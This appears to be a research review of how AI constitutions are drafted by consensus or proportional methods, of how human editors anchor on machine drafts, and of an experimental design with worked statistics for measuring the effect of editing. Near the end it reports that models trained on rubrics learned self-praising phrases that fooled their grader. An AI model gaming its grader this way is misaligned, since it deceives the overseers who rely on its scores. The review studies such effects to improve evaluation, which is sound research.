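The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can endorse. Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight its statements gave to the minority in each group by placing every text on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after criticism, so the criticisms moved the text towards the minority. Participants' own opinions also converged. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of the question grew by about eight percentage points, but didn't change among people who only read one another's opinions. The pattern was similar in a separate sample of 200 people that matched the British population.

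Some critics doubt that a system should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. It also reports Palomo Hernández's objection that the choice of training data, goal and voting rule already builds in an opinion about what deliberation is for.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every opinion in it. This makes sense for a citizens' assembly, but it would cause trouble in a constitution, where a statement like "People disagree about whether an AI should discuss abortion" might win everyone's approval without helping a judge choose between two answers.

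*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces several statements, which may contradict one another. The method is meant to represent opinions in proportion to how common they are. If five statements are to represent 100 people, each should represent 20 of them, and any 20 people with similar opinions are entitled to one.

To make this precise, suppose that $n$ people share $k$ statements, and that the method matches each person $i$ to one statement, $\omega(i)$, with equal numbers per statement. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be the rating person $i$ would give to statement $\alpha$. The list is representative if there is no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ for which

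$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \ \text{ for everyone in } S.$$

In the example, this rules out a case where 20 people would all rate the same statement at 5 or more, but each got a statement they rate below 5. The condition covers every statement anyone could write, not just those already proposed.

At each step, the method chooses the statement with the highest 20th-best rating among the remaining people, matches it to the 20 who rate it highest, and sets them aside. This prevents the complaint just described. If 20 people did have that complaint, all of them would still be available at the step that first set any of them aside. The method could then have chosen the statement they wanted, which would have had a 20th-best rating of at least 5, so the statement it did choose must have had a 20th-best rating at least as high. Everyone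 set aside at that step therefore rated their statement 5 or more, including someone with the complaint, which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that a model can always find the best statement and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. In a test, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, call the original implementation "largely a proof of concept". They prove a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow and that also allows a limit on the total length of the list.

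Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 Americans, had the method draft five statements, and asked 100 other Americans to rate them. They then matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o instead read all the opinions and wrote five statements in a single step, 78 did. The researchers also checked each list against the other's statements. The largest group with a complaint of the kind described above had five people for the method's list and nine for GPT-4o's, both well below 20. The elaborate method was therefore at most a little better in this trial.

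A person counted toward the 84% if they liked the one statement matched to them, however much they disliked the others, so the figure also doesn't show that people accepted the whole list. Three of the five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them and one took a position in between. Across these five statements and GPT-4o's five, the average rating was only 2.74 out of 6.

That is appropriate for a survey of public opinion, but a constitution applies all its principles to every user, so somebody would still have to decide what a model should do when the statements conflict. Fish and colleagues considered spreading each person's claim to representation over several statements, but found that this would lead to vague, inoffensive ones. Group-aware consensus probably has a similar effect. An editor who wants a usable constitution may therefore have to choose between principles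 vague enough for nearly everyone to accept and clear ones that some people reject.

### Ratification and behaviour

Fish and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes uses, participants should vote on both the finished list and statements that other participants have written. The organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a group with a valid complaint. This would protect people from a model's mistakes without requiring anyone to understand the model, but only where some participant had written a better alternative.

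Bell and colleagues also describe their constitutions as candidates for discussion and ratification. They warn that their scores are not votes, because the people whose comments went into the principles never saw the result. The comparisons of whole lists are not a vote by those people either, since the 51 people who made them were a separate sample and saw the new list beside only one alternative.

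Participants' time limits how much they can ratify. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back. One question took about 15 minutes in the Habermas Machine experiments. At that rate, discussing each of the 75 principles in the 2023 public constitution would take nearly 19 hours. It would be more realistic to vote on the whole list and discuss only the most disputed principles.

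Even an informed vote on the final text would show only that people accept the text. Klingefjord and colleagues, Tessler and colleagues, and Fish and colleagues did not report training a chatbot on the text their participants had approved. Bell and colleagues did train models, but didn't show the models' answers to survey participants because many of the hostile prompts were too offensive. So none of these projects checked whether a model trained on an approved text behaved as the people who approved the text expected.

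Bell and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on a list of principles may not improve in the way voters expect. Accuracy was the most common reason people gave for their choice between the two lists, but the two trained models did equally well on MMLU. This is unsurprising, since choosing between answers to hostile prompts can't teach a model many new facts. On those prompts, the model trained on the new list did produce less misinformation, so a voter who expected it to be more careful with dangerous requests would have been right. Anyone who expected better answers to ordinary factual questions would probably have been disappointed.

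## Studies of people who review machine drafts

An editor who starts from a machine's draft may end up with a list of principles that reflects the draft more than their own judgment. Most experiments on this effect use other tasks, such as writing short essays with an assistant, labelling quotations, checking figures and correcting medical notes. Findings from tasks that depend on opinion carry over best, because those tasks, like editing principles, have no answer key. Checking a figure against a table is a weaker parallel, since a careful reader can find the right answer. Correcting medical notes falls in between. A reviewer can compare a note with what happened in the consultation, but has no similar record to check a list of principles against.

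### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without suggestions. The others saw continuations suggested by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. They could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

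People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. (The figures come from a logistic regression, so "twice" probably refers to odds, in which case the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%.) Only 11.5% of participants' sentences came entirely from the assistant, so they weren't just accepting its suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose own opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

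GPT-3 is old, and the researchers deliberately chose a strong slant, so the size of the effect may not apply to a model asked for a neutral list of principles. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar effect in two later experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that people's attitudes moved towards the views in the assistant's suggestions, and moved further than when they read static text instead. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and it also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. A suggested principle could therefore influence an editor who rejects it.

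*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one reason. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered. Similarly, voters in the 2023 public project could choose only among the statements they were shown.

Labelling is closer to curation, because reviewers decide whether to keep each suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people tag excerpts from community conversations with themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Among people who worked without help, the majority picked 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. Among those who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority picked 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, basing vaccine decisions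 on data, rose from 4 to 19.

The reviewers' labels also made GPT-4 look better than it was. GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and wrong labels, when compared with labels people made unaided. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied a task even closer to drafting principles, in which analysts listed the topics in a set of documents. According to Schroeder and colleagues, analysts who had seen a model's list produced different lists from those who hadn't. They grew more comfortable with the suggestions over time but still complained that some labels were too broad.

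### Accepting wrong suggestions

A reviewer can also accept something that is wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew where the errors were. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could find only by applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen.

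Editors of principles mostly face problems that are hard to spot by reading, since a principle can read well and still work badly when a judge applies it.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Editing a constitution usually involves a similar imbalance, since keeping a principle takes no work and rewording it does. Beck and colleagues' result suggests that this imbalance leads to fewer edits, but not necessarily to a worse list.

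Hurried reviewers probably rely on the draft more. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistant influenced people who finished in under 160 seconds nearly twice as much as those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, though, so those who wrote quickly may also have cared less about the subject. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which anchoring increased when people had less time to decide. Their own study was a poor test of tiredness, because checking ten tables took only about nine minutes. An editor going through Gaebler and colleagues' 329 rubric items would have much longer to get tired.

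*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) summarises research on machine translation in which correcting a poor draft sometimes took more effort than translating from scratch. Editors also risked making only light changes to flawed text that they should have rewritten.

Doctors seem less inclined to accept drafts as they stand. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials, clinicians seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always edited those they did use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial covering 10,679 replies in which physicians spent no less time replying. In examples, they kept the draft's pleasantries and changed its substance. Human review can also catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a fall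 in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. But a doctor knows the patient and is responsible for the message, while someone editing a constitution will never meet most of the people it affects.

### Noticing what is missing

Adding a missing principle takes more thought than deleting a bad one, because the reviewer has to come up with it. The most direct evidence on how people divide their effort comes from *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), in which software developers edited rubrics that a model had drafted for judging bug fixes. They deleted material from 39 rubrics, modified 14 and added material to 3. No draft needed a complete rewrite.

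These counts fit the idea that people overlook omissions, but the drafts may also have had few omissions to find. Some edits loosened rubrics that accepted only fixes resembling the reference solution, so the drafts' main fault may have been that they required too much. Testing which explanation is right would need an independently written rubric for each bug, like the human rubrics in RubricBench.

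Language models are clearly worse at noticing missing entries than wrong ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers took 240 answer keys for vocabulary tasks, added two wrong entries or removed two right ones, and asked models to repair them. The models caught 71% to 86% of the additions but only 10% to 15% of the omissions. One model also tried to delete about two correct entries from every undamaged key, which makes its success with additions less impressive. Omissions were still harder to catch after the researchers allowed for such false alarms.

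Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same pattern in medical notes. Eight versions of an LLM judge scored a note with added or altered content below the correct note 79% to 94% of the time. When the note was instead missing a fact, they scored it lower only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

The evidence about people is less consistent. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as other errors, but *For the record* cites simulation studies to argue that omissions may be especially hard to spot. What reviewers look for also matters. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of notes written by three commercial products, points out that looking for what is missing is different from checking what is there.

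A physician also has a good idea of what a complete note contains. Editors of principles are less sure what a complete set contains. They are more like the lawyers in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), who must redo the research to discover that an AI-drafted filing has left out an important precedent. It is therefore reasonable to conjecture, though not established, that editors miss omissions more often than bad entries.

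### Criteria that change as people see outputs

Even careful editors may not know what they want until they see what a model does. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who used language models in their work try EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. Participants had a model extract names, such as company names, from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria for judging the results, which participants could edit, delete or add to. They then graded results as good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their grades.

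Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the suggested criteria. They typically deleted some and added one or two of their own to fill gaps. But their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants wanted new criteria when they saw a new kind of bad result, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two other participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only for most names.

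Two participants graded some results before they looked at any criteria. They found this useful, but still revised their criteria later. Another participant sometimes gave a bad grade to a result they thought was fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The study was small and had no comparison group, and its criteria covered a single task. A constitution covers many more situations, so its editors can probably foresee even less well what each principle will do. The principles Anthropic added against preachy answers fit this pattern. A list that someone approves before seeing any outputs is best treated as provisional.

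A change of mind isn't always an improvement, however. The people who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. An editor who softens a principle about honesty after reading fifty slightly misleading answers could likewise have got used to them, which is a form of anchoring on the outputs.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found evidence of both benefits and drawbacks. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used services like theirs, and five language models to write criteria for judging a chatbot's answers. Each wrote criteria after reading the request, then revised them after reading three answers. The criteria drifted again, but they also converged, because all the groups started writing about features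 in the answers.

The experts contributed much of their specialist knowledge before they saw any outputs. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Reading the outputs first might have drawn the experts' attention away from requirements like this, which may not have appeared in any output.

### Disagreement between editors

Two people can approve the same sentence and mean different things by it. In Shankar and colleagues' study, all participants wanted no hashtags in the extracted names. Given a tweet with "#Nike", one wanted the model to extract nothing, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which tested only for the symbol, so it matched one participant's grades but not the other's.

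Experts also disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently reviewed 250 possible omissions in 25 machine-written hospital summaries. They agreed that 71 were clinically meaningful but disagreed about another 70.

Reviewers' backgrounds explain some of the differences between them. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, lay users asked for plain language, clear layouts and affordable food, while dietitians asked for specific amounts of protein and fibre. The experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that people on average made fewer edits to AI-written scientific abstracts than to human-written ones, but that those with doctorates made more.

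The evidence on whether reviewers' attitudes towards AI affect their work is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that people who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors, but they measured attitudes for fewer than half of their participants. In the abstracts experiment, neither experience with AI nor trust in it significantly affected editing.

Evidence about employers' influence is more indirect. Jakesch and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people who develop AI systems hold different values from the wider public. This is a reason for caution when only company staff edit principles, as in OpenAI's internal review. But the difference could come from education or from who chooses such jobs, rather than from the employer.

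A shared written standard can reduce disagreement. When Fox and colleagues asked two models how serious various omissions were, the models agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66. Two clinicians who used the rubric on separate sets of findings matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade off. Chen and colleagues cite another project in which shared rubrics raised agreement between people. Somebody would still have to write the standard for a constitution, and the editors may disagree about the standard instead.

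### Remedies

Several simple remedies have failed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, but these participants' attitudes still shifted. Schroeder and colleagues told one group that the suggested labels came from AI, and people still adopted them. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy, with no clear effect. They also showed some participants three wrong suggestions at the start, which might have made them more suspicious, but this group did no better on the remaining tables.

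Writing their own list first should give editors something to compare with the draft, but the closest evidence comes from a perception task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 32.7% of the time, so answering first didn't make them immune to its influence. To find out whether it helped at all, researchers would need a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

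The evidence is better for a similar procedure in models. Fox and colleagues' judges detected more omissions when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two versions missed most of the notes with omissions, flagging 36.9% of them and 6.2% of complete notes. A human editor could use this procedure by listing the situations a constitution should cover, then looking for a principle that deals with each.

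Software can also suggest what might be missing. In 24 of the 25 hospital summaries in *OmitEHR*, the program's ten highest-ranked suggestions included at least one omission that both clinicians considered meaningful. People can evidently recognise gaps when software points them out, though the clinicians also had to reject many suggestions.

Showing editors several drafts could plausibly weaken the influence of any one of them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest offering alternative ideas or showing how confident the model is, but they tested neither. An editor could compare two extracted lists of principles, like those Clifford and colleagues got from PRISM.

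Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study supported reviewing examples beside each principle, and one thought everybody should look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. In a related test, *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding short examples to human-written criteria raised agreement between human and LLM judges by 3% to 4%. When a model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 15% to 20%. The experiment tested how well judges apply criteria, not how well people edit them, but it suggests that editors should choose the examples themselves and keep them short.

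The way a tool presents suggestions can change how people edit. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared an ordinary chat window with comments attached to exact passages of a text. With the attached comments, writers made more selective edits, pasted fewer words and felt more in control, but the quality of their revisions was about the same.

Two editors working independently can catch more problems than one, and the 2023 public project used this method for splitting and merging statements. The two clinicians in *OmitEHR* marked an average of 106 omissions each and 141 different ones between them, so a second reviewer added about a third. Keeping only the omissions both marked would have left 71, fewer than one reviewer found on average. Double editing therefore works best for finding gaps if the editors discuss every suggestion instead of dropping those that only one of them made.

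Two editors who start from the same draft are not fully independent. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five reviewers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without seeing its suggestions and on 38% when the labels were highlighted for them. Agreement between editors is more informative if at least one worked without the draft.

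## How the effect of editing could be measured

The most direct test of human editing would be to train some models on a machine-proposed list of principles and others on the same list after people had edited it. Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that had done this. The design below is therefore a proposal, though researchers have used most of its parts separately.

### The nearest existing studies

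The closest test measured only how editing changed an LLM judge's labels. The Google engineers Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a judge assess 115 bug fixes with rubrics drafted by a model, and again with versions that developers had edited. With the edited rubrics, the judge's agreement with human verdicts rose from 70% to 78%. The share of valid fixes it accepted also rose, from 66% to 93%, largely because the edited rubrics allowed more kinds of fix.

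This is good evidence that editing can change a judge's labels, but weaker evidence that it improves them. The human raters had used the edited rubrics to reach their verdicts, so a judge given the same rubrics would probably agree with them more often even if some of the edits were bad.

In *APTER*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on two versions of the same rubrics, only one of which had gone through a final round of checking and rewriting. They kept the prompts, judge, settings and amount of training the same. The model trained on the rewritten rubrics scored higher on all four tests, by 2.4 to 5.0 points. But models rather than people did the rewriting, and there was only one training run for each version.

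*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compares 339 constitutions, including human-written, machine-written and automatically amended ones. The researchers put each constitution in a model's prompt and did not train on any of them.

### Five versions of one list

The experiment would need five versions of a list, or "arms":

1. the raw list, exactly as the model or algorithm proposed it
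2. an automatically refined list
3. a paraphrase, which changes the wording but is meant to keep the meaning
4. a human-edited list
5. a list edited by a second group of people, who haven't seen the first group's work

The last four would all start from the raw list. The prompts, judge, executor and amount of training would stay the same throughout.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Raw list, judged twice | The judge's inconsistency |
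| Raw list and paraphrase | The effect of wording alone |
| Raw and automatically refined lists | The effect of clean-up by software |
| Automatically refined and human-edited lists | What people do differently from the software |
| The two human-edited lists | How much depends on who edits |

Without a paraphrase arm, researchers could easily mistake the effect of rewording for the effect of human judgment, because rewording a principle can change a judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for emotional support conversations in several forms, including a plain requirement and a negated sentence with the same meaning. Across six models, verdicts differed between equivalent forms in 11% to 15% of cases. One judge correctly stated that a counsellor had ended with a summary, then marked this as a violation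 of a Korean rule against ending without one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which two equivalent sets of instructions led to different winners in 5 of 20 cases.

The paraphrase should change the same principles as the human edit, and about as many words. A related experiment on rubric repair shows why the amount of rewriting matters. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the clauses that five judges disagreed about most and, separately, an equal number of other clauses. On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between judges by 0.074 more than rewriting the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Since the number of rewritten clauses was the same, the choice of clauses must have mattered.

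The design includes a second group of editors because one group's list can't show what editing does in general. In a preliminary test at Google, three engineers each judged 52 fixes twice, once with a rubric they had written and once with a colleague's. Each engineer's two sets of verdicts agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.49. Two engineers using the same rubric agreed more, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.84. The engineers wrote these rubrics from scratch, so editors who share a draft may differ less. But if the two edited lists differ from each other as much as they differ from the raw list, the result reflects those particular editors more than the general effect of editing.

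### Effects on the text

The experiment would measure effects at four levels: the text, the judge's labels, the trained model, and the opinions of the people concerned.

To measure how editing changes the text, the editors would record every deletion, merger, rewording and addition, with a reason for each. The Google engineers did something similar and found that developers had changed 88% of the drafts. The median change was 14% of the draft's length, and the largest was 70%. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that one run of automatic editing reworded 879 of 2,949 criteria, and that the average criterion grew from 14.3 to 18.2 words.

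Such counts measure how much the text changed but are a poor guide to the consequences. An editor can reverse a principle by inserting "not", or rewrite a whole paragraph without changing a single label.

### Effects on the labels: a worked example

*The numbers in this example are invented.* A judge uses the raw list to choose between the answers in 2,000 pairs. When it repeats the task with the same list, it makes the same choice on 81% of pairs. When it uses the human-edited list instead, its choices match the first run on 73%. So 27% of the choices changed, but 19% would have changed without the edit. The edit accounts for about 8 percentage points, or 160 pairs.

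If the two percentages are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19 + 0.73 \times 0.27}{2000}} = 0.013,$$

which gives a 95% interval of 8 ± 2.6 points, or about 5 to 11. The interval should be wider if many pairs share a prompt, since those pairs aren't independent evidence. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.25 within prompts, it grows to about ±3.7. Researchers can handle this by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs.

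Suppose the labels from the paraphrase match those from the raw list on 77% of pairs. Four of the 8 points could then come from rewording alone, which leaves 4 for the change in content. The interval for those 4 points is ±2.7, or ±3.8 allowing for the shared prompts, so the effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The edit clearly changed the labels, but about half of that change may have nothing to do with what the editors meant.

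One paraphrase isn't enough to establish even this, because the interval accounts for the choice of pairs but not the choice of paraphrase. The edited list's 73% would stand out if five paraphrases scored between 75% and 79%, but not if they scored between 70% and 84%.

The judge should also run the edited list twice, because editing can make a list clearer or more confusing. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the judge picks answer A in pair $i$ with the raw list, and $q_i$ the chance with the edited one. If $R$ and $E$ are the repeat agreements for the raw and edited lists, and $X$ is the agreement between the lists, then on average

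$$\frac{R + E}{2} - X = \text{mean of } (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

If the edited list's repeat agreement is also 81%, the result is 8 points, as before. If it is 89%, the result is 12 points, and using only the raw list's repeat agreement would have understated the effect. Under this formula, a result of 8 points could mean that the edit completely reversed the judge's choice on 160 pairs, or that it moved the judge's chance of picking A from 25% to 75% on 640 pairs.

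The invented 81% and 73% resemble what Clifford and colleagues found when the same model reread principles and when different models read them, but many judges are more consistent. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the same model's majority verdict 98% to 99% of the time. However, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that in one test Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The noise therefore has to be measured for the judge and data in use.

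A small number of changed labels doesn't prove that an edit is harmless, because the text of the principles may have little effect on the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of medical criteria and left the answers unchanged. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases with one model's answers and 32.2% with another's. Including a list with a few deliberately reversed principles would help check for this problem. If even that list changes few labels, the judge's labels are weak evidence about the effect of subtler edits.

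An edit can also change labels without improving them. In the example, the raw and edited lists gave different labels on 540 pairs. Suppose the edited list matches people's choices on 290 of these and the raw list on the other 250. The edit would then add 40 correct labels, raising reconstruction accuracy by 2 points, with an interval of about ±2.3. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment would clearly show that the edit changed the labels but leave open whether it improved them. Similarly, in the rubric repair experiment, agreement between judges rose on the news summaries, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change.

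### Effects on the trained model

If two lists rarely disagree, models trained on them will probably behave alike on most prompts, so the test should focus on new prompts where the lists favour different answers. To find these, each list should be run several times, keeping only the prompts where each list consistently favours a different answer. A single run would be unreliable, because 19 of the 27 points of disagreement in the example are noise.

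The researchers should also test the trained models on ordinary prompts, since training can produce behaviour that wasn't in any of the original answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that learned to praise their own answers, with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the grader. An edit that makes such self-praise more effective might look harmless on a fixed set of answer pairs.

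*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) offers a careful way to measure the resulting differences. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether they became more self-interested. Each model answered every question twice, to show how much its score varied when nothing had changed. He used six paraphrases per question and resampled whole questions. He also compared models trained on harmful advice with one trained on correct advice, since training on harmless text can change a model too.

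His results suggest that an edited constitution is worth testing with reasoning both on and off. A Qwen model trained on advice that was 75% harmful gave acceptable answers about as often as the comparison model when it could reason first, with a difference of 1.2 points. With reasoning switched off, it did so 30.4 points less often. Testing an edited constitution only with reasoning on could likewise miss most of its effect.

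When training uses documents based on a constitution, a neutral document can serve as a further control. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a fictional handbook on careful work, written to resemble Claude's constitution in structure and tone but without its ethical content. The researchers used nearly the same process to produce training data from both texts. Such a comparison separates the effect of a constitution's values from the effect of training on that kind of text.

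Each list also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, and each list gets $n$ runs, the smallest difference that an experiment will detect 80% of the time is roughly

$$2.8 \times s \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With a hypothetical $s$ of 2 points, this gives 4.6 points for three runs per list, 3.5 for five and 2.5 for ten. The true figures are a little higher with so few runs. With that much variation, two single runs on identical rubrics would differ by at least 2.4 points about 40% of the time. That difference is as large as the gain on medical questions that Wang and colleagues report from their single pair of runs, though their variation between seeds could be smaller.

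If the models seem to behave the same, the researchers should report how large a difference they could have missed. A finding of no difference is much more informative if the confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 1 than if it runs from −10 to 10.

### Opinions of the people concerned

The last measurement is whether people approve of the final text and of the behaviour it produces. Participants would compare whole lists, since Bell and colleagues found that ratings of single principles can give the opposite result. The same people would then compare answers from the trained models without knowing which list each model was trained on. This would show whether some people like the edited list but prefer the answers of the model trained on the raw one, which a survey about the text alone would miss.

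The editors shouldn't be participants, because they would recognise and favour their own work. The participants should include people whom the model's behaviour will affect. For example, a hospital's doctors and patients could reasonably disagree about how cautious a medical chatbot should be.

### Crediting single edits

If the edited list has an effect, the next step is to find out which edits caused it. The simplest method is to undo one edit at a time and measure again. But the effects of individual edits often don't sum to the total effect, because edits interact.

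Suppose an editor deletes a principle favouring long answers (edit A) and adds one against repetition (edit B). The table gives the share of the trained model's answers that are padded, again with invented numbers.

| Edits made | Padded answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| A only | 22% |
| B only | 23% |
| Both | 20% |

Together, edits A and B reduce padding by 20 points. Undoing A raises it by 3 points and undoing B raises it by 2, so they seem to explain only 5 of the 20. Both look unimportant because either edit alone achieves most of the reduction. The opposite can happen if the raw list has two principles that reward padding. Deleting one may achieve little until the other is deleted too, and undoing either deletion then brings back nearly all the padding that the two removed. The effects measured by undoing each deletion separately would add up to more than the total reduction.

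Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the editor could have made the changes. In the table, A reduces padding by 18 points if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, for an average of 10.5. B's average is 9.5, and the two add up to 20. In general, if $N$ is the set of $n$ edits and $v(S)$ is the result when only the edits in $S$ are made, the credit for edit $i$ is

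$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Twenty edits produce $2^{20}$ possible lists, more than a million, so researchers would sample some of the orders or group the edits. With four groups (deletions, mergers, rewordings and additions), there are only 16 lists. Some combinations make no sense, though. If an editor merged two principles and then reworded the result, researchers can't undo the merger and keep the rewording.

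*MetaRubric* includes a training experiment with groups of this kind, although the edits were automatic. Undoing both the rewording and the changes in weights lowered scores by 3.2 points on one medical test and 4.4 on another. The rewording had a larger effect than the weights on the first test, and a smaller one on the second.

Credits measured with one judge may also not hold for another. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure how single adjectives in a prompt affect a model's performance. Formal words such as "academic" helped OpenAI's o3 most, while words such as "plain" hurt it. The pattern was nearly the reverse for GPT-4o-mini.

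Testing a single criterion doesn't require a training run for each version. The system in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) generates a good answer that violates the criterion, edits the answer so that it complies, and compares the two. If compliance doesn't make the answer better, the criterion may be unnecessary. A person could use the same method to check a principle before deleting it.

### Repairs and changes of values

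Some edits are meant to make a list of principles predict people's choices better. An editor might clarify a vague principle, or remove one about hot sauce that doesn't help with other conversations. Researchers can test these edits on choices the editors haven't seen.

Other edits, such as deleting a principle that rewards padding, are meant to depart from people's choices and should lower reconstruction accuracy. If ten repairs raise accuracy by 3 points in total and one change of values lowers it by 3, the overall score stays the same, even though both kinds of edit worked as intended.

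Editors should label each edit as a repair or a change of values before testing it. For a change of values, they could also predict its effects. Suppose an edit is meant to penalize padding, and the editors pick 100 pairs of answers where the padded one should now lose and 100 where nothing should change. If the edit changes 60 labels in the first set and 5 in the second, while paraphrasing the principle changes about 5 in each, the edit worked roughly as intended.

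This still doesn't show that the intention was good. Judging that requires a standard from outside the preference data, such as the views of the people affected, the views of specialists, or a test of whether the model helps with something dangerous. Disagreement between the two groups of editors also helps identify which changes need wider discussion.

It isn't always easy to tell repairs from decisions about values. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which models from several companies apply a constitution to the same conversations. When the models disagree, a program finds the ambiguous section and drafts a correction for a person to review. The correction repairs the wording, but it can also involve a decision about values, such as whether a rule against graphic content covers a photograph of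 a wound.

### Cost and blinding

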